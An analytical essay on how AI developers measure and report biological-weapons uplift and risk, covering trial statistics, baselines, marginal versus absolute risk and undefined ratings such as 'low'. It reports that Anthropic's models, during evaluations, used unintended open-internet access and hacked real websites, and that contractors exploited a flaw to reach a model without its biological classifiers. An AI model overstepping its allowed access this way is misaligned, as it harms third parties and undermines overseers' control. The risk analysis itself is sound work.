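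In its February report, Anthropic gave a proportional rise of 50% or more as an example of a "very large increase" in the likelihood of a global catastrophe. A ratio works well for comparing one risk with another, because a 50% rise in probability adds half as much expected harm as was there before. But it can't show whether the resulting risk is tolerable, because the same 50% rise could take a yearly probability from 1 in a million to 1.5 in a million, or from 10% to 15%.

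### From uplift to expected deaths

To get from uplift to harm, an analyst also needs to know how many people would try and how much damage each success would do. If both stay constant, the calculation is short:

added harm = number of attempts × absolute uplift × harm per success

Righetti, a researcher at the AI governance non-profit GovAI, built a fuller version for one scenario, in which an individual or very small group engineers a virus to cause an epidemic. He divided potential attackers into three types. For each type, he estimated the number of people, what share could synthesise a virus in a laboratory, how many would be caught or stopped, and how many would try in a given year. He then estimated the chance that an attack would grow into an epidemic, and how many people would die if it did.

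His main scenario is unusually specific about uplift. In it, a randomised trial finds that an extra 10% of STEM graduates can synthesise influenza viruses, and an expert panel judges that AI systems help to create "satisfactory" attack plans. The table shows his central estimates of the share of each group that could synthesise a virus. The last two columns are derived from those estimates.

| Group | People | Able without AI | Able with AI | Ratio | Extra people able |
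|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhDs in laboratory biology | 150,000 | 20% | 40% | 2 | 30,000 |
| STEM graduates | 20 million | 1% | 11% | 11 | 2 million |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1% | 1% | 10 | 1.8 million |

Neither the ratio nor the absolute uplift is much use here without the size of each group. The PhDs have the largest absolute uplift, at 20 percentage points, but account for less than 1% of the extra people able to make a virus. The third group has an absolute uplift of under one percentage point but accounts for nearly half of them.

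The number of attempts may also depend on the uplift. Righetti assumes that about 0.3 in a million capable PhDs would try to make a virus each year, with or without AI. For capable STEM graduates, he assumes that AI would double the rate from 0.03 to 0.06 in a million. Multiplying by the number of capable people, and ignoring for now those who would be stopped, gives 0.006 attempts a year by STEM graduates without AI and 0.132 with it. The trial would detect only the elevenfold rise in the number of capable graduates, not the full 22-fold rise in attempts. Attempts by PhDs would rise from 0.009 to 0.018 a year because AI would double the number who are capable. STEM graduates would therefore go from making fewer attempts than PhDs to making about seven times as many.

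After allowing for attackers who are stopped and attacks that fizzle out, Righetti estimates that the yearly probability of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. These estimates assume that nobody adds further safeguards. They come from simulations over wide ranges, so multiplying his central estimates doesn't reproduce them exactly. For example, 0.15% of his central estimate of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic is 3,750, not 2,000.

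Righetti's 90% range for expected deaths with AI is very wide, from 1,200 to 305,000 a year. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) reviewed his work and gave their own estimates, with a median of 8,000. Their agreement with him is somewhat reassuring, but they had seen his report, and nobody has much data on how often capable people attempt such attacks. If the true rate of attempts were a tenth of what he assumes, expected deaths would also be a tenth as high, and no test of a model's abilities would reveal the error.

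Still, the exercise gives "significant" a definite meaning that others can dispute. A developer could decide how many added deaths it would tolerate at most, then calculate the uplift that would cause them. In Righetti's scenario, a gain of 10 percentage points among STEM graduates corresponds to about 12,000 added deaths a year. If harm rose in proportion to uplift, a developer with a limit of 120 added deaths a year would have to rule out a gain of just 0.1 points. An uplift that looks trivial in a trial could therefore exceed the developer's own limit.

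Expected deaths are an average, though, so they don't show how rare or severe the event is. In Righetti's scenario, no such epidemic would happen in about 99 years out of 100, but in the remaining year it might kill millions. He concludes that the added risk would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which requires either thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. But that definition covers only the size of a harm, not its probability. To judge whether 12,000 expected deaths a year is acceptable, a reader still needs a tolerability level.

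### Marginal and absolute risk

When the baseline includes rivals' models, uplift concerns marginal risk, meaning the risk one developer adds. The counterpart of marginal risk is absolute risk, which is unrelated to absolute uplift. Anthropic's February report used "absolute risk" for the industry-wide risk if every developer acted as Anthropic does, but Anthropic's policy also uses it for the risk remaining after the company's own safeguards. A statement that absolute risk is low could therefore describe either the whole industry or one company's models.

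Marginal risk can be zero even when absolute risk is substantial. Suppose three companies offer equally capable models, an attacker needs only one of them, and their availability creates a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe. If any one company withdrew its model, the attacker would use another, so each company's marginal risk is zero. All three could truthfully report that they add no risk, even though together they are responsible for the 1%.

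Measuring only marginal risk can also hide a gradual rise in total risk. Suppose that each new model increases the yearly probability of an epidemic by a tenth compared with the best models already available. Each developer compares its model with its rivals' and reports no significant uplift. After 20 releases, the probability would be about 6.7 times (1.1²⁰) as high as at the start, enough to raise it from 0.15% to 1.0%, the entire increase in Righetti's scenario. Five developers that each released a model every three months would make 20 releases in a year. Every report would be accurate by its own standard, and no single release would have triggered stronger safeguards.

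A fixed baseline prevents this. Because OpenAI compares its models with the tools of 2021, it could treat its GPT-5.6 models as High in biological and chemical risk, however little they added to the models already available. Anthropic's 2023 baseline for novel weapons has the same effect. But a fixed baseline becomes harder to test against every year, because researchers can deny the comparison group access to AI but can't easily find participants who have learned nothing from it, or restore the internet of 2021.

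Defenders of marginal comparisons can reply that only the added risk is attributable to a given release. If an attacker could get the same help elsewhere, withholding the model would prevent no attacks and would deny everyone else its benefits. Anthropic makes a related argument for its February policy change. It writes that if one developer paused to improve its safety measures while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

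This reply is right that a company deciding whether to release a model should care about what the release would change. It is much less convincing as an account of whether the situation is safe, which is what most readers want from a risk report. It also takes rivals' models as given. Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis in terms of the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems", but a rival could describe Anthropic's systems in the same way. Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next company's report and may prompt that company to release sooner.

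The new model must also be compared with the help an attacker could actually get. A rival's model might match it in tests without safeguards but refuse every dangerous request in public use. Releasing the new model with weak filters would then add a lot of risk, even though its capabilities were not new.

Both companies restrict their use of marginal arguments. If a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, but only if it judges that this would not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. This last condition prevents OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer, but how far it can lower its safeguards still depends on how weak the rival's are. The word "meaningfully" also raises the baseline problem again, because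 several small reductions might each pass even if together they would not.

Anthropic promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risk, even if they add little to the risk from other developers. If it finds that industry-wide risk is high and justifies continuing partly on the grounds that it adds little to that risk, it must also publish an analysis of its competitors and explain how the comparison affected its decision. If this argument plays a major role, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. These are useful safeguards against an unannounced change of baseline, but the requirement to publish applies only once Anthropic itself has judged the industry-wide risk "high".

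Anthropic goes further in its industry-wide recommendations, which say that, for known weapons, a developer should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams "will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm" by using or stealing its models. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's previous policy presented some of these recommendations as unilateral commitments. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz asks who decides whether an argument is strong, and presumes that each company will judge its own. He adds that the February policy had no commitment for the case he considers most likely, in which Anthropic faces a strong competitor with worse safety measures.

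"More likely" is also incomplete without a baseline. The recommendation limits the total risk from a developer's models if the baseline is a world without advanced AI, but it would permit the 20 small steps if the baseline includes rivals' models. A developer can publish both comparisons. In the invented trial, it would report that the new model raised novices' success at planning by 30 percentage points compared with using the internet and by one point compared with using the best rival model.

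## "Significant" in statistics and in practice

In the invented trial, 40% of novices with the new model wrote an acceptable plan, against 39% of those with a rival's model. That gap could be due to chance, or it could be real but too small to matter. Statisticians call a difference significant if chance alone would rarely produce one as large. In ordinary English, and in most safety policies, a significant difference is one big enough to matter.

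A difference can be statistically significant without being practically significant, and vice versa. Researchers with millions of participants could be almost certain that a model saves its users ten seconds, but with only ten participants they could easily miss a model that doubles the number of people able to make a virus. The second case is the dangerous one because a developer can then report "no significant uplift" in the statistical sense while readers take it in the practical sense.

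### What a small trial can miss

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the model had no effect. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05. A 95% confidence interval is a range of effect sizes that fit the data reasonably well. If the trial were repeated many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true effect. Power is the probability that a trial will find a significant difference if an effect of a given size exists.

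A trial with low power can miss even a large effect. In Righetti's scenario, AI raises the share of STEM graduates who can synthesise influenza viruses from 1% to 11%, which corresponds to about 12,000 additional deaths a year. Suppose a developer tests a model with this effect on 40 graduates, using a harmless virus, and gives half of them the model. The most likely result is that nobody succeeds without the model and two people succeed with it. The p-value is then 0.49, far above the 0.05 threshold for significance. If nobody in the control group succeeds, at least five of the 20 graduates with the model must succeed for the difference to be significant. The trial's power is about 5%, so the developer would find "no significant difference" about 19 times out of 20.

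A confidence interval would show how little the trial has narrowed down the effect. For the most likely result, the interval runs from a loss of 8 percentage points to a gain of 30. To have a 90% chance of detecting the true effect, the developer would need well over 100 people in each group.

### Showing that an uplift is small enough

To show that an uplift is tolerable, researchers have to test whether it falls below a set limit, rather than whether it differs from zero. Drug companies use a similar test, called a non-inferiority trial, to show that a cheaper drug is not much worse than an established one. They first state the largest loss of effectiveness they would accept, then check whether the whole confidence interval for the loss falls below that limit. An equivalence test sets limits in both directions, but only the upper limit matters for dangerous uplift. A developer would state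 the largest tolerable uplift before the trial, then show that the upper end of the confidence interval falls below it.

The table applies both approaches to four possible results, with a limit of five percentage points.

| Interval for the uplift, in points | Test for a difference | Test against the limit |
|---|---|---|
| −8 to +30 | Not significant | Inconclusive |
| −2 to +3 | Not significant | Below the limit |
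| +1 to +4 | Significant | Below the limit |
| +7 to +15 | Significant | Above the limit |

The first two results would both be reported as "no significant uplift", but only the second is reassuring. In the third, the model gives a statistically significant uplift, but one that the developer had declared tolerable.

The two approaches also give developers different incentives. A developer that tests for a difference is more likely to find "no significant uplift" if it recruits fewer people. If it has to show that the uplift is below a limit, a small trial makes this harder, because the confidence interval will be wide and will probably extend past the limit.

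*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends equivalence tests whenever a trial finds no significant difference. It also recommends planning for 95% power to detect the smallest effect that raises safety concerns, because overlooking a dangerous effect is worse than a false alarm. Its example of such an effect is a fivefold improvement, which is a lenient threshold. In Righetti's scenario, a model that raised graduates' success rate from 1% to 4% would fall below it, but would add about 3,600 deaths a year if harm rose in proportion to the gain.

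A strict limit on uplift can be impossible to prove with a trial. If 1% of novices succeed unaided and a model adds nothing, a developer would need about 1,700 people in each group for a 90% chance of ruling out a gain of one percentage point. Ruling out a gain of a tenth of a point would take about 170,000 in each group. No laboratory could run that trial, so a developer with such a limit would have to rely on other evidence, such as the strength of its safeguards.

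Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, report a pilot in which ten novices tried to make bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. They conclude that statistical power and formal hypothesis tests don't make sense for uplift studies, because people vary too much and the outcomes are too hard to measure. They instead favour describing in detail how AI changes what people do. Such descriptions can explain why a model helps or fails to. But the paper's argument also assumes that nobody currently needs a go/no-go answer from these studies, and developers need one when they decide whether a model requires stronger safeguards.

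### Early trials and the dispute over corrections

Two trials published in early 2024 shaped the debate, and both found no significant difference. RAND, an American research organisation, randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and an AI model. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the difference in how viable the plans were had a p-value of 0.64. With only 15 teams, only a very large effect was likely to reach significance. The teams used models from summer 2023 with their safeguards on, and some teams ran into refusals, so the result is weak evidence of what the models could have done without them.

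In OpenAI's trial of GPT-4, 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students who had taken some biology answered questions about creating a biological threat. Some had only the internet, while others also had GPT-4. Graders scored the answers for accuracy and completeness on a ten-point scale. Experts with GPT-4 averaged 0.88 points higher for accuracy and 0.82 points higher for completeness than experts without it. For students, the differences were 0.25 and 0.41 points. OpenAI reported that none of these gains was statistically significant.

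That verdict depended on a correction for multiple comparisons. A researcher who runs 20 tests on a useless model, using the usual threshold of 0.05, can expect about one to look significant by chance. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, so with ten tests a p-value has to fall below 0.005. OpenAI had compared several outcomes, and it acknowledged that the gain in accuracy would have been significant if it had compared only accuracy. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that the correction had hidden a worrying result.

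Vaccaro and colleagues also warn that strict corrections can conceal real risks, and they ask researchers to publish corrected and uncorrected p-values alongside effect sizes and confidence intervals. That would have let readers apply their own standard to OpenAI's data. But even an undisputed p-value would not show whether a gain of 0.88 points out of ten brings anyone closer to a weapon. The gain might have been in details that any competent biologist could look up, or in the one step where attackers usually fail.

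### Anthropic's planning trial

The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers in July 2025 and credited only Anthropic with running such a trial. For Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. The control group had the internet, which Anthropic chose as the most easily accessible alternative to a model. The other groups also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

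Unlike OpenAI in 2024, Anthropic tied its result to numerical limits on uplift. It judged that an uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep risk at acceptable levels, and that an uplift of at least 5 times, or a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, would create significant additional risk. Controls averaged 25% ± 13%, people with Opus 4 averaged 63% ± 13%, and people with Sonnet 4 averaged 42% ± 11%. The uplift was therefore 2.53 times for Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Sonnet 4.

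Whether these results exclude an uplift of 2.8 depends on what the ± figures mean, and Anthropic does not define them. They could be standard deviations (how much individual scores varied), standard errors (the uncertainty in each average), or the half-widths of 95% confidence intervals. The table gives an approximate 95% interval for the uplift under each reading.

| If ± denotes | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
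|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation, with nine people per group | 1.8 to 3.6 times | 1.2 to 2.5 times |
| Half-width of a 95% interval | 1.4 to 4.4 times | 0.9 to 3.0 times |
| Standard error | 0.8 to 7.6 times | 0.5 to 5.3 times |

For Opus 4, the data do not exclude 2.8 under any reading of the ± figures. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion less formally, judging 2.53 too close to the limit to rule out dangerous capabilities. For Sonnet 4, the data exclude 2.8 only if the ± figures are standard deviations. The trial alone may not have justified clearing Sonnet 4, but Anthropic also relied on other evidence, including conversations in which biosecurity experts probed the model.

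Much of the uncertainty comes from the control group. The uplift is Opus 4's score divided by the controls' score, and an error of 13 points is about a fifth of Opus 4's score but more than half of the controls'. More controls would have narrowed both intervals.

The upper limit was also flawed because controls scored 25%, so even a perfect score would have been only a fourfold uplift, or a raw gain of 0.75. No model could have reached either figure that Anthropic associated with significant additional risk unless the controls had scored lower.

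The scores are also hard to interpret as a measure of danger. Every participant, including those with Opus 4, made at least one critical error. An average of 63% could therefore mean that participants were close to a working plan, or that they did well on the steps that matter least.

### Why laboratory and computer trials disagree

Two later trials used similar models from 2025 and produced nearly opposite headlines. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, in a real laboratory over eight weeks. At random, 77 were given the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without safety classifiers, while the other 76 had only the internet. The main outcome was completing three tasks that represent steps in building a virus from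 its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI and five without it completed all three, so the headline was "no significant difference".

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer. In the headline result, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The table compares some results from both trials.

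| Setting and task | Internet only | With AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory: all three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Laboratory: growing human cells | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Computer: practical virology questions | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Computer: questions on human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| Computer: virology design, with the key paper supplied | 58.2% | 53.4% |

Part of the gap arises because 4.16 is an odds ratio. It compares the odds of a correct answer, meaning the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Zhang and colleagues estimate that accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, a factor of roughly 3.5. If the controls had been right half the time, the same odds ratio would have meant a rise to 81%, a factor of only 1.6.

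The differences between the tasks explain more. Someone who copies a correct answer from a model gets full marks on a computer test, and the models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help. In the laboratory, participants also had to keep cells alive. Both groups there rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because video shows technique better than text does. Models also often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task, and novices were poorly equipped to notice these errors. In the computer trial, AI gave no advantage on the virology design task, possibly because the researchers gave all participants the paper they would otherwise have had to find.

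The trials also produced different amounts of data. Only nine people completed the laboratory workflow, whereas ten people in the computer trial answered written questions over two months, and another 47 did longer coding tasks. Many answers from each person narrow the interval, but ten people are a weak basis for claims about novices in general. Those ten alternated between working with and without AI, so they were not randomly assigned.

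*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) advises against directly comparing uplift estimates from written, computer-based and laboratory studies. It recommends measuring separately how well people find information, plan experiments, troubleshoot, carry out physical work and recover from failure. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main label for such studies, partly because the word doesn't specify which quantity a study estimates.

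The laboratory result is weaker evidence of safety than its headline suggests. Hong and colleagues planned the study for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the success rate they observed among controls, the study had only about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success and 73% power to detect a tripling. The 95% interval for the ratio of success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62.

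The data would have been easier to interpret if a limit on acceptable uplift had been set in advance. The interval for the absolute uplift, calculated from the raw counts, runs from about −10 to +7 percentage points. A developer that would tolerate a gain of up to ten points on these tasks could say the trial had met its limit, but one that would tolerate only five could not. The statement by Hong and colleagues that AI "did not substantially increase" completion is therefore true or unproven depending on what "substantially" means.

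Other results from the same trial point towards a modest benefit. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked and succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the fact and estimate that AI multiplies success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability of at least some benefit at about 86%.

The cell-growing task also shows that nearly identical estimates can fall on opposite sides of the 0.05 threshold for significance. Among all participants, those with AI were 1.25 times as likely to succeed as those without it (p = 0.059). Among the 128 who attended nearly every session, they were 1.28 times as likely (p = 0.025). The estimate for all participants is safer to rely on, because people who stay in a trial may differ from those who leave.

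### Amazon's rule for material uplift

Gupta and colleagues, most of whom did the work at Amazon, give "material uplift" a numerical definition. In their study, 527 people with limited relevant training planned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, and experts scored the plans without knowing who had used Amazon's pre-release model. Gupta and colleagues count an uplift as material if it is statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction and is at least 10% of a scoring scale's range. It must meet both conditions when people write a plan from scratch with the model, and also when they use the model to improve a plan they wrote without it.

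The radiological plans met this definition, while the biological, chemical and nuclear plans did not. This rule is much better than leaving "material" undefined, because a model can fail it, and did in one area. But each condition makes uplift harder to find. A model that turned complete beginners into competent planners would pass if it could not also improve their existing plans, even though an attacker may well start from nothing. A model that raised scores by 15% of the scale would also pass if the sample was too small to make the gain statistically significant. Gupta and colleagues do not check whether the interval excludes a gain of 10%, so "no material uplift" could mean either that the effect is small or that it is uncertain.

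The 10% requirement is an absolute threshold, so it is especially lenient when successes are rare. Experts rated each plan's chance of causing mass casualties from 0 to 100%, so a material uplift on that scale means a gain of at least ten percentage points. For biological plans written with the model, the lowest average rating was 2.6%. Even if the model accounted for all of that, the gain would be far below ten points. The model could still have provided material uplift on other scales, such as the accuracy of individual steps.

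### What harmless tasks and volunteers can show

Every trial uses a safe proxy for building a weapon. If the proxy is easier than the real task in every way that matters, failure on it is good evidence that people would fail at the real task. Hong and colleagues made their laboratory trial easier by providing an equipped laboratory and all the materials, and by splitting the workflow into separate tasks. But the trial was also harder in some ways, because participants could not ask an expert, study at home or continue after eight weeks. A real attacker might do all three, so the low completion rates don't establish that novices would fail at the real task.

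The trial provides some evidence about tacit knowledge, but it is mixed. More than half of the control group learned to grow human cells without a teacher, a skill biologists usually learn from a mentor. This supports Brent and McKelvey's view that people may overestimate tacit knowledge as a barrier. The other core tasks were considerably harder than experts had predicted, which supports the opposite view.

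Written plans are further from the real task. Anthropic calls text-based trials "substantially weaker proxies for real-world scenarios". The ratings Amazon used are experts' predictions about plans that nobody carried out, and graders may reward a plan for being well written.

Participants also have no wish to hurt anyone. Amazon's volunteers played an invented attacker with a life history, a grievance and, in most scenarios, $7,500 to spend. Such a role gives people a goal but not the persistence of somebody who has spent years pursuing it. Measured uplift could therefore be lower or higher than a real attacker's. A determined attacker might gain more than a volunteer by working at a model's mistakes until they were fixed, or might gain less because they could have found the information without AI.

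Vaccaro and colleagues propose testing how well proxies predict performance on other, similar tasks. In one version, a proxy would qualify if it explained at least 25% of the variation in people's results on those tasks. That would exclude useless proxies, but a qualifying proxy could still leave up to three quarters of the variation unexplained. Researchers can check the predictions only on safe tasks, so whether a proxy also predicts performance on the dangerous task remains a judgement.

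### Trials with newer models

Developers release new models faster than researchers can run large trials. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026, after several stronger models had come out.

Later trials have been smaller and have often involved experts. For Claude Mythos Preview, released to selected organisations in April 2026, Anthropic ran one uplift trial on virology protocols and another on a catastrophic biology scenario. Biologists with PhD-level training scored an average of 0.64 out of 1 with the model and 0.37 with only the internet, a statistically significant difference. According to *RSP Evaluations*, a summary of Anthropic's results, people in the virology trial made an average of 4.3 critical errors with Mythos Preview and 6.6 with the older Claude Opus 4.6, but nobody produced a complete protocol. The statistical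 and practical questions have separate answers here, because the model made a real difference but the protocols still would not have worked.

In June, Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model did not cross its threshold for novel weapons. "Significantly" seems to describe the size of the help, but Anthropic gives no figure for it, so readers can't tell how much more uplift would cross the threshold. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the next version, discusses how far Anthropic's verdict on novel weapons depends on "human-intensive evaluations".

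Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rates Beam, an open-weight model that anyone can download and modify, "Limited" for biological weapons. This rating means that the model causes no material shift in the balance between attack and defence, and no material expansion of threats relative to comparable open-weight models. Unlike Amazon's rule, the definition puts no figure on "material". On a test of practical knowledge about human pathogens, Beam scored 61%, the highest of 13 open models and about twice the expert reference score. All 13 models beat that reference, so Beam's similarity to the others is little reassurance. Reflection AI notes that a similar virology test does not directly assess how much a model improves a user's performance in experiments.

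To keep up with new releases, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using earlier trials to fit a formula that predicts uplift from benchmark scores, and running new trials when the prediction is worrying. The formula would be easy to apply, but its accuracy would depend on the earlier trials. A formula fitted to trials of computer tasks could badly overestimate what novices achieve in a laboratory, and there are too few laboratory trials to fit one to those instead.

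## Ratings such as "low" and "very low"

Most readers of a risk report never look at the trials and see only a one- or two-word rating for each threat. The table shows the ratings in Anthropic's two 2026 risk reports.

| Threat | February | August |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment in high-stakes settings (called "sabotage" in February) | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Automated research and development | Very low | Low |
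| Known chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | Low but not negligible |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty | Low but not negligible |

The August wording for weapons comes from Mowshowitz's summary in *Anthropic Risk Report*, which gives one rating for both kinds of weapons. He adds that Anthropic was less confident than before in its rating for automated research.

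The labels are hard to rank even within one report. Taken literally, the February ratings imply that the risk from automated research was lower than the risk of sabotage, since only the sabotage risk was described as "not negligible". But Anthropic may have just left that qualification out of the rating for automated research. Directly below these ratings, Anthropic wrote that "risks are low for each of our priority threat models", where "low" includes "very low", although the two are separate levels in the table.

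The February summary gives no probability or time period for any label, and it uses "catastrophic" in its ordinary sense, without setting a minimum amount of harm. Mowshowitz, writing about the August report, doubts that anyone has strict definitions of "very low", "low" and "medium", and calls its conclusion "kind of vibey".

The August report does give some probabilities for novel weapons. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic puts the chance that a given well-resourced actor attempts to develop such a weapon at 1–10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1–10%, and the chance that somebody then uses or accidentally releases the weapon at 5–20% per decade. Multiplying these gives a range of 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 500 for each actor. For the whole threat, Anthropic's high estimate is 1 in 50 per decade and the lowest estimate it cites is 1 in 20,000, which would be consistent with about ten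 such actors.

These numbers describe the threat but don't define "low", which at the high end would cover a great deal of expected harm. Anthropic notes that a 1% yearly chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could imply hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage, and it thinks a novel weapon could do at least ten times as much damage as COVID-19. The high estimate, 1 in 50 per decade, is about 0.2% a year. A 0.2% yearly chance of ten times the damage means twice the expected damage of Anthropic's COVID-19 example. Mowshowitz thinks even the high estimate is too low. An optimist who started from 1 in 20,000 would get expected damage 400 times smaller, and might also call the risk "low".

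### Why the misalignment rating rose

Constantin reports that Anthropic raised its risk rating from "very low" to "low", citing "recent incident disclosures related to model behavior in cybersecurity evaluations". Anthropic added that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'". Constantin concludes that the change reflects uncertainty rather than new evidence.

That distinction is too sharp, because an incident can disprove no step of an argument and still be evidence that the people who made it tend to overlook things. Mowshowitz gives the example of an evaluation in which Anthropic's models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its past tests.

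Doubts about an argument can greatly increase a risk estimate based on it. Suppose the yearly risk of catastrophe is 1 in 100,000 if Anthropic's argument is sound and 1 in 100 if it has a serious flaw. With a 1% chance of such a flaw, the overall risk is about 1 in 9,000. If the incidents raise the chance of a flaw to 10%, the overall risk is about 1 in 1,000, even though nobody has found a mistake in the argument.

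Greater uncertainty can therefore be a good reason for a higher rating. But a reader cannot tell whether Anthropic made an estimate like this one or changed the word as a precaution while its estimate stayed the same. Senior staff also disagreed about raising the rating, according to a review of the misalignment section that Anthropic requested from an instance of Claude Mythos 5 and published. The instance, which had access to internal documents and Slack channels, described the decision as "genuinely contested inside the company". Without a scale, the senior staff could have agreed about the probability and disagreed only about what to call it.

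Mowshowitz also finds it inconsistent that Anthropic says its arguments would probably support "very low" for misalignment overall, while its Claim 8 rates one component, the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, as "low". If the labels stood for numbers, this would be an error, because the overall risk cannot be lower than the risk from one component. Since they don't, Anthropic could reply that "low" sometimes includes "very low", as it did in February. Mowshowitz himself is inclined to rate the overall risk "medium".

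In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview used an intermediate wording, "very low, but higher than for previous models". The comparison is more informative than "very low", because it would be false if Mythos Preview were no riskier than its predecessors. But it doesn't give the size of the increase, and because "very low" has no upper limit, the risk could increase any number of times and still be rated "very low". In June, Anthropic rated the risk "very low" again for Claude Mythos 5. The August report covers Mythos 5 and a more capable internal model, and rates the risk "low". The ratings from February to August show that the risk went up, but not whether it rose by half or a hundredfold.

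The change also had no obvious consequences. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic was keeping its strongest model internal but was not slowing development broadly. In February, Anthropic had justified continuing its work by saying that each risk was "low". That word already covered "very low", so Anthropic could keep the same wording after the rating changed. In August, it again concluded that its work passed a cost-benefit test.

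### The gap in the weapons filters

The other revision changed a rating that Anthropic had already published. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that filter biological content did not run on any traffic through Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where contractors talk with models and rate their answers. Constantin reports that roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges.

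The cause was a flag meant only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the logging, so nobody could find the affected conversations without going back to the raw transcripts. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many vendors had no screening that could stop "even CB-1 threat actors", the individuals and small groups in Anthropic's threat model for known weapons. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

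After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything the contractors had written. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 were deliberate tests of the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 of the deliberate tests. They found a handful of conversations that could be put to good or harmful use, but no clearly concerning misuse.

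Anthropic judged it very unlikely that the gap had raised real-world risk, partly because the conversations were mostly short. Even so, it now rates the risk its models posed in February as "low" instead of "very low", because it took the discovery as a sign of "other, similar issues unknown to us". It had already found another issue on the same platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an access key, which gave them about two weeks of access to Mythos Preview without its biological classifiers.

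A definition of "very low" would have let outsiders check whether the gap was big enough to change the rating. Suppose all 50,000 contractors were STEM graduates. In Righetti's scenario, 11% of such graduates could synthesise a virus with AI, and about 6 in 100 million of those would try in a given year. That gives a yearly chance of about 1 in 3,000 that any contractor would make an attempt, and many attempts would fail. This would hardly matter if "very low" meant a yearly chance of catastrophe below 1 in 100, but the gap alone could have invalidated the rating if it meant below 1 in 100,000. The calculation leaves out anyone who took the job to get access to the unfiltered model. Anthropic concedes that a threat actor could probably have got a job with one of its vendors before April 2026.

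Anthropic twice raised its risk rating from "very low" to "low", once after break-ins by its models and once after a failure of its filters. Readers can't tell from these ratings whether the two increases in risk were similar in size.

### Words with stated meanings

Intelligence analysts ran into this problem in 1951. Sherman Kent, who later led the CIA's Office of National Estimates, helped write an assessment that called an attack on Yugoslavia by Soviet allies "a serious possibility". A State Department official asked him what odds this meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which shocked the official, who had assumed the odds were much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase with him what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

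Kent told this story in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), where he proposed fixed meanings for a short list of phrases. Several fields now have such scales. Intelligence Community Directive 203 (2015) sets one for US intelligence agencies, and a 2010 guidance note sets another for authors at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Aviation regulators define theirs in guidance on aircraft design. The table shows some terms from the low end of each scale.

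| Scale | Term | Stated meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Kent | Almost certainly not | 7%, give or take about 5 points |
| US intelligence | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| US intelligence | Remote | 1–5% |
| IPCC | Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| IPCC | Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |
| Aviation | Remote | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100,000 per flight hour |
| Aviation | Extremely improbable | At most 1 in a billion per flight hour |

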